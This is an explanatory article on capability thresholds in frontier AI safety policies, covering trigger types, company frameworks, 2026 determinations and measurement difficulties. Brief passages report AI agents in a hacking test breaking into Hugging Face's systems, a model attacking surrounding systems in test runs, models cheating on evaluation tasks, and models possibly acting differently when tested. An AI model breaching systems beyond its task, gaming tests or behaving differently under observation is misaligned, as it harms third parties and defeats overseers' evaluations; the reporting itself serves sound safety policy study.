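# Capability thresholds: rules triggered by what an AI model can do

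## What a capability threshold is and how it differs from other triggers

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model triggers stronger safeguards or legal duties. In the usual example, a company decides before training a model that it will not release the model without extra protection if the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Such thresholds appear mainly in frontier AI safety policies, the rules companies publish for testing their most advanced ("frontier") models and responding when one becomes dangerous. Companies use this type of threshold more than any other, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Lawmakers have mostly preferred triggers based on the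 amount of computation used in training.

### The three parts

A complete capability threshold consists of a described ability, a test used as a proxy for it, and a consequence. Holden Karnofsky gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). The ability is to advise a malicious person interactively so that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky specifies that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10%.

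The consequence is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy or even store the model.

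The test is harder to supply. A test of whether a model can do a given thing is a capability evaluation, and the ideal one here would be an experiment with two groups of amateurs. Both groups would have basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, and one would also have the model. The gap between their results is the model's uplift: how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. Nobody can run this experiment, since the task is to build and release a weapon, so Karnofsky describes several substitutes:

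- Participants attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel. The transcripts show where an adviser helps most, and researchers can turn them into automated tests.
- The model answers written questions about chemistry or biology. This was the most common kind of evaluation when Karnofsky wrote.

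Answering written questions is easier than advising someone on weapons, which is the task people worry about. A model that does badly on the questions is therefore unlikely to be much use as a weapons adviser, but a good score doesn't establish that a model would be useful.

A low score is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard to bring out the most the model can do. This effort is called elicitation. It matters because a model may fail under one prompt and succeed under another, or succeed once it has extra tools or further training. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggests that developers let outside testers train the model further. It also suggests giving them a version without its safety measures, because a user who gets around those measures will have something close to that version.

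Developers also need time to react, so they can set an alert threshold, a test score below the capability threshold that warns them when a model is nearing the dangerous level. The UK government calls this a buffer threshold. In its paper, the government also says that tests should fit the description of the threshold well enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. It acknowledges that the science of evaluation probably could not yet supply such tests for every risk.

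Specialists disagree on whether the definition of a capability threshold should include the safeguards it triggers. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute convened at the AI Action Summit, defines a threshold as an ability together with its matching safeguards. It notes that others use the term for the ability alone and regard safeguards as a response to it. The wider definition is more useful for governance, because under the narrow one a company could announce that its model had crossed a threshold without having any obligation to act.

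### Compute, risk and outcome as triggers

A compute threshold is a number of computing operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Legal thresholds run to 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They measure the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. Their main advantage is that a developer can forecast the total before training begins. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) accepts compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but rejects it as a basis for deciding whether a model may be released. The reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, while a low threshold can leave evaluators with too many large, harmless models to examine.

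A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the model's abilities. Other industries have long used them. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. An AI equivalent might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a given number of percentage points.

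One common way to put a single number on risk is expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm of each success

A model's ability most directly affects the chance that an attempt to do harm succeeds. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to do harm and can get hold of the model, and the harm from each success depends partly on how well society has prepared. Ability is therefore a proxy for risk, and training compute is a less direct one because it is a proxy for ability.

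Nobody can yet estimate the factors in a risk threshold well, which makes risk thresholds hard to rely on even though they would seem preferable to the other kinds. AI developers have no equivalent of aviation regulators' accident records and knowledge of how parts fail. (The OECD reports that some participants in the summit discussions pushed back on this, pointing out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds.) Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the routes from a model's abilities to harm and works out the level of ability at which risk would pass that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on from day to day. This approach helps keep thresholds consistent. Without a common measure of risk, a company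 might set its cyber threshold at a much more dangerous level than its biology threshold and never notice. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a hard limit on estimated risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates.

With an outcome threshold, the developer first lists intolerable outcomes, then writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring them about, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of them. The Frontier Model Forum credits this approach to Meta.

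Both "uniquely" and "uplift" imply a comparison with some baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two. A developer can compare its model with the tools that existed at a fixed date, such as 2023, and accept that this will hold it back if less careful rivals have since released something similar. Or it can compare the model with whatever is available now, which allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, suppose the limit is an increase of five percentage points in the chance of some attack, and three developers in turn release models that each add four points. No model crosses the limit, but together they raise the chance by twelve points.

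The labels are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" to mean levels of ability. The UK government used the same phrase for limits that it tied to dangerous capabilities. Google uses the term "Critical Capability Levels", and Karnofsky uses "tripwire capabilities". In February 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed outcome thresholds as a separate type, but by June it had placed "outcome-focused thresholds" at a later stage in the process. In the June scheme, a capability threshold determines whether a model needs more safeguards, and a deployment threshold determines whether the safeguards are good enough for release or further training. According to the OECD account, no universally accepted definitions exist. It is therefore safer to check which quantity a company measures than to rely on its label.

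### One model under four triggers

The triggers can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. A company trains a mid-sized model using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is very good at biology, and the company offers it only to laboratories it has vetted. In tests, people with a general science education have almost no chance of making a certain pathogen with existing tools, but succeed one time in five with the model's help. The table compares this release with an open download of the same model, and with a much larger model that is good at translation and poor at biology.

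| Trigger and limit | Biology model, vetted laboratories | Biology model, open download | Very large translation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: 10^25 FLOP | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Capability: helps amateurs succeed more than one time in ten | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Risk: ten expected deaths a year | Not crossed, if the weights stay safe | Crossed | Not crossed |
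| Outcome: someone releases a pathogen that they could not have made otherwise | Depends on the scenario | Crossed | Not crossed |

The risk row depends on guesses about what people will do. If an open download led to five attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success, and each success killed 10,000 people, expected harm would be 5 × 0.2 × 10,000, or 10,000 deaths a year. Among vetted laboratories, the company might expect one attempt in a thousand years, which gives 0.001 × 0.2 × 10,000, or two deaths a year, well under the limit. But a 1% chance each year that thieves take the weights and publish them would add 100 expected deaths in the first year, ten times the limit. That would reverse the verdict, and nobody knows the probability of theft with any confidence.

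The outcome row depends on how the company wrote its scenarios. Vetting keeps the model out of an outside attacker's reach, but if the attacker is a disgruntled laboratory employee, the model does enable the harm, even if such a person would rarely try. Koessler and colleagues saw a similar habit in how companies set capability thresholds in 2024. The companies focused mostly on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and much less on how likely that was.

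The capability result doesn't depend on any of these guesses, so it is the same for both releases of the biology model. This makes the capability threshold the easier trigger to apply, but it also means the company's vetting isn't taken into account. That omission matters less if the threshold triggers an appropriate requirement. In this case, crossing it should oblige the company to secure the weights well, which would also keep the risk estimate under its limit.

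### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the company's pledge to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures that their abilities called for. A week later, the evaluation group METR, then named ARC Evals, proposed a general version for all developers. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to state which abilities it can handle with its present protections, and when it would have to stop. According to METR, a good policy covers limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. In METR's bioweapons example, the developer needs strong security against theft before building the model, and controls on misuse before deploying it.

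The UK government took up the idea in October 2023, just before it hosted the AI Safety Summit. Its paper put "responsible capability scaling" first in a list of nine voluntary safety processes for companies, and suggested steps such as warning customers that they could lose access to a model during a pause.

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme case, the UK government announced, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds. The commitments let companies define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment setting, so a company could comply without setting any capability thresholds.

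That September, Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original proposal, explained the common form to a wider audience. He called such rules "if-then commitments", a term he credits to an earlier paper. Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay the model if they are not ready.

Much of the appeal of a capability threshold is that its requirements apply only if a model reaches it, so people who expect dangerous models soon can agree to the same rule as people who expect them late or never. Those who expect them soon think the rule will bring real protections before long, while the others think it will require little more than some testing. METR tried to appeal to both groups from the start, including people who wanted a moratorium on AI development. A written threshold also helps with planning, because a company that forecasts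 when its models will reach it can give its security team a deadline.

But this agreement depends on evaluations accurate enough to show when the condition holds, a proviso that METR attached. Karnofsky grants that people who think the danger is huge and imminent are unlikely to find the approach cautious enough, since no test can fully rule out a hidden ability, and that some others doubt the value of weighing costs and benefits in advance at all. The approach is also poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents rather than in a single catastrophe. And a careful developer that stops may fall behind a careless one. Both METR and Karnofsky therefore allow for escape clauses, under which a company may carry on if its rivals do, and both expect that voluntary promises will not be enough without regulation. METR edited its post a month after publication, when readers worried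 that it might seem to offer such policies as a replacement for law.

A conditional promise is also easiest to make while the condition is remote, and for biology it did not stay remote for long. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

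## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The nine belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds. METR's count was generous because it included Meta, whose limits are outcome thresholds, and Magic and xAI, which set thresholds without committing to thorough elicitation.

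The dangers the policies cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which models do the work of improving AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each addressed all three, but they set different thresholds.

### How the three companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with High capability could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a model with Critical capability could open an unprecedented route to such harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Anthropic used to pair its thresholds with numbered packages of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), but it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

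| | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | High: helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work itself when connected to equipment | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | One threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, another for novel ones |
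| Cyber | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No threshold |
| AI research | High: amounts to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or automates the work of any Google team that improves AI | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |

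In biology, OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, which guards against risk creep. Google DeepMind's threshold also includes expected harm, so applying it requires a rough estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. Anthropic's wording before 2026 was closer to OpenAI's. Its CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threshold covered significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and CBRN-4 covered substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

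The companies' policies differ most on cyber. Anthropic never had a formal cyber threshold, only a statement that it was assessing the capability, and it removed that statement in 2026 without giving a reason. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer thinks cyberattacks are likely to be catastrophic. A model that OpenAI would rate Critical for its hacking ability might therefore cross no threshold at Anthropic, although Anthropic could still choose to restrict it.

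### From evaluation to decision

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could cause severe harm with a given ability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, approves the threat model, and the company derives a threshold from it. Evaluators then run automated tests and ask experts to probe the model. The advisory group weighs the results and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

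The rating determines when protection is required. A High model needs security controls during development, and its safeguards against misuse must be in place before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, since someone could steal it or it could do damage inside the company.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance. If the case for going ahead with a model rests partly on how little it adds to existing risk, the decision must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review, and it approves the reviewers Anthropic selects, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

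At both companies, the developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results. The people who do this work are therefore important, and outsiders can't easily check on them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

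### Safeguards without proof

A company rarely knows that a model has crossed a threshold, especially in biology, where nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question. Companies have therefore come to switch on safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed one. Anthropic wrote this rule into the second version of its policy, which required it to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below.

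The rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. This is reasonable when missing safeguards could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, while needless ones only waste computing power and block some legitimate users. But the rule also lets a company add safeguards without determining how dangerous a model is, so the public may learn only that the model has extra protection. And it works smoothly only if the safeguards are ready and affordable. Anthropic later argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because the next set of safeguards would have been very costly or might have meant a pause.

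Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model crossed CBRN-3, only that it could no longer exclude this as it had for earlier models. Anthropic had outlined its plans for these protections in October 2024:

- Extra vetting for customers who need looser limits.
- Classifiers, which are smaller models that screen prompts and answers as they pass.
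- Slower monitoring that examines completed answers for threats.
- A rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.
- A rule that several people must authorise access to the model's weights.

Anthropic had just made the standard slightly easier to meet, amending a footnote on 14 May so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a company can weaken an if-then commitment by relaxing the required safeguards as well as by changing the capability threshold that triggers them.

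OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser and other software for the user. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in that category.

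### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

When OpenAI published its framework in 2025, it had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from that time. It had to do so in the summer of 2026, while dealing with a separate emergency. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

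On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the break-in. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

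On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring took a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth as much as running the monitored models. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, so the capability threshold explains only part of the slowdown. The threshold's clearest direct effects were the restrictions on Astra.

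OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently revealed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On this test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that escaped a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a hardened operating system.

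A company can get much stronger evidence about a model's hacking ability than about its abilities in biology, because a tester can watch the model break into a test machine, which is very close to the actual harm.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it is hard to say whether they are good enough because the framework set no required level of assurance for safeguards. The forum post had criticised that omission in 2025.

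OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI warned other users that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

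The experience persuaded OpenAI that its framework was out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, and it does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by the end of November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes parts of the new approach, including a safety review before a model can move from research to use by staff and another before release. It also says that it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

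In its next major determination, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had passed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Crossing the threshold for known weapons commits Anthropic to keep at least its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had reworded the threshold for novel weapons in May, saying that the new text better described the threat it was worried about.

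### What Anthropic changed in 2026

By then Anthropic was working under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the language that had implied a pause. Anthropic had called the old policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It now argues that such a commitment makes sense only if other developers do the same, because otherwise it would fall behind. Anthropic and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argue that the old thresholds had proved ambiguous.

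The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping the ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons and publishing a risk report every three to six months. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding and include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights and, at certain thresholds, a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to promote these measures but does not commit to adopting them alone.

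The old policy was less firm than many readers thought. An escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The clause was at first limited to an extreme emergency, but Anthropic later broadened it. Williams and Freund say the new policy changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if others did not follow, while it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

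Anthropic also changed its AI research threshold. Under the old policy, the next threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4. The remaining threshold, the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, had previously defined the higher level, AI R&D-5.

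After readers asked what the new wording meant, Anthropic clarified in April that AI must double the rate at which capabilities improve, not just the productivity of researchers. The two can differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still be held up by a shortage of computing power for their experiments.

Williams and Freund were mainly critical at first. They argue that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible warning because it would have hurt Anthropic, and a risk report that admits to high risk while defending a release would not get the same reaction. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. They add that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have promised more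 by itself, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models, and it still largely evaluates its own work.

They defend this in part by arguing that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk each model added. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also point out that the company kept its existing protections and promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

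They give particular weight to two additions. One is the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to proceed. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic defends several claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The other is a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, almost three months early.

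### The AI research threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the new policy's AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the filing goes further than the "cannot rule out" rule because Anthropic declared the threshold met partly on the basis of a forecast.

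In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside group METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, nearly four months before Anthropic's filing.

Under version 3.0, crossing this threshold commits Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals on its list. Soon after its listing, the company went further and postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident, and said it would allow time to improve the protection of model weights and raise alignment standards. Anthropic had said in April that it remained free to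 pause whenever it saw fit. Outsiders cannot count on a voluntary delay in advance, though it may protect the public as much as a required one.

On 30 November, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building anything more powerful, and the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. Anthropic had used much the same argument in February to explain why it would no longer promise to pause alone.

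## Can a capability threshold be measured?

A capability threshold works as a rule only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. The case that they can rests on four claims:

1. A company can word the threshold exactly enough for different people to apply it in the same way.
2. Tests show what the model can really do.
3. Test scores track danger in the real world.
4. A developer that sees evidence of a crossing will announce it.

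All four hold up better for hacking than for biology.

### Exact wording

Most thresholds in biology depend on an adjective that has no agreed definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the policies of six companies and finds that all of them look for uplift that is "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Developers must use their own judgement about what these words mean, so two companies could run the same test on the same model, get the same result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

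Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons referred to "significant help" for people trying to make them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company acknowledged that this wording, read literally, described Claude Opus 4.7 and many earlier models. Anthropic set the literal reading aside because it did not match the danger the company had in mind, and reworded the threshold the next month. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but outsiders cannot rely on a threshold if the company that wrote it can set aside its wording.

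*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight companies scored 10% or less on whether they define their thresholds in numbers, and Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, got 25%. The companies were no more exact about safeguards. For example, none specified the maximum share of jailbreak attempts it would allow to succeed. These scores depend on the researchers' judgement and cover only what companies publish, so a company with a vague policy may still have careful internal rules.

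Thresholds for some abilities can be worded exactly. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold in AI research is whether a model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. People could still argue about what counts as a generation, but the dispute would be about something observable.

Microsoft's policy defines capability levels qualitatively, by who a model helps and what it helps them do. In biology, a model reaches the high level if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education who is trying to make and use a known weapon. Microsoft argues that such descriptions leave useful flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. A number chosen too early can be exact but wrong, since a pass mark on a written test is uninformative once every new model passes.

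That is a good reason to keep changing the tests, but a company can still say before each round which results would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic did something like this when it set a twofold improvement as the warning level in its biology trials. The EU's code of practice also encourages this by calling for measurable risk tiers.

### What tests show about ability

METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

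Counting a cheated run as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. Neither choice is clearly right, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task but might have done it honestly without the shortcut. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it on one estimate and above it on the other two. The method is also less reliable at the higher figures. Anterola and colleagues had already decided against using time horizons in their own proposal because METR's test contained few tasks that the best models could not complete.

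Results also depend on how much computation the testers allow. In one test of hacking ability, a model tries to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Testers limit the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that can't finish the attack within the testers' limit might finish it for a criminal who allows more tokens. Repeating a test can also change the result. The UK AI Security Institute first reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and later reported six of ten. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

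Evaluators can deal with part of this by deciding in advance on the budget, the tools, the number of attempts and how to treat cheating. Different companies' results would then be comparable. But a model's failure on a test would still show little about what it could do under other conditions, which is one reason to set an alert threshold.

### From test scores to danger

AI models do far better on written biology tests than their measured effect on real work would suggest. On a test of practical problems in virology, the best models score about 52%, while human experts score about 22%. These scores alone do not show that a model could replace an expert adviser.

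A randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) was much less conclusive. It compared 153 participants, some with help from AI models and some without. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, against 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five, which is too few to show a difference either way. On a typical individual task, the researchers estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

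The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little direct evidence about models from late 2026. Anthropic, which supported the trial, considers the results ambiguous and points out that developers release more powerful models before such studies finish.

Anthropic's trials are also inconclusive. Participants' scores for laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold warning level. Anthropic judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

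They explain the gap between test scores and practical help by dividing a biological attack into stages, from planning and obtaining materials to release and avoiding detection. An attacker must get through every stage, so the chance of overall success is a product:

chance of success = chance at stage 1 × chance at stage 2 × … × chance at the last stage

An attacker's overall chance of success depends on the chance of completing each stage, assuming the earlier stages are complete. Written tests mostly measure how much a model helps with the stages that depend on information, such as planning. Once a model has made a sound plan almost certain, a better model can add little at that stage, and the overall chance stays low if the attacker lacks materials or practical skill.

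This reassurance may not last. Biological design tools and automated laboratories could make the practical stages easier. Also, if an attacker has several ways to complete a stage, a calculation that considers only one underestimates the danger.

The Frontier Model Forum sensibly recommends combining several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biology threshold. The Forum concedes that it is still unclear which combination would be enough.

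Cyber tests resemble the harm itself more closely, but they are imperfect. For example, every model starts with the same way into the simulated network, while a real attacker has to find one.

### The grey zone and the incentive not to declare

Anthropic expected its thresholds to build agreement about danger. If a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. Anthropic now says preset levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models clearly approached some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models do too well on quick tests for Anthropic to argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high.

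Karnofsky calls this gap a "grey zone" and expects companies to remain in it for a long time. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, he wrote, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for serious risk to be prevented, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. A company that paused alone in the grey zone might seem to be raising a false alarm.

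Karnofsky also argues that strict consequences distort the judgements that trigger them. He thought a pause under Anthropic's old policy would badly damage the company and do the public little good, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards would be strong enough in time. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. His account supports a change he wanted, but it is also an insider's admission that Anthropic's assessments were under commercial pressure.

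Critics see that pressure as a reason for more precise rules instead, because vague ones leave a company more room for motivated reasoning. A company that names the decisive result in advance can at least be caught ignoring it. Karnofsky thinks this criticism is fair but incomplete, because a fixed promise can also commit a company to the wrong safeguard, or encourage its staff to meet the letter of a rule without serving its purpose.

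Which side is right depends partly on what the policy is for. Stelling and colleagues suggest that flexible language may suit a company that is still learning how to manage risk. But vague commitments are hard for regulators or the public to check.

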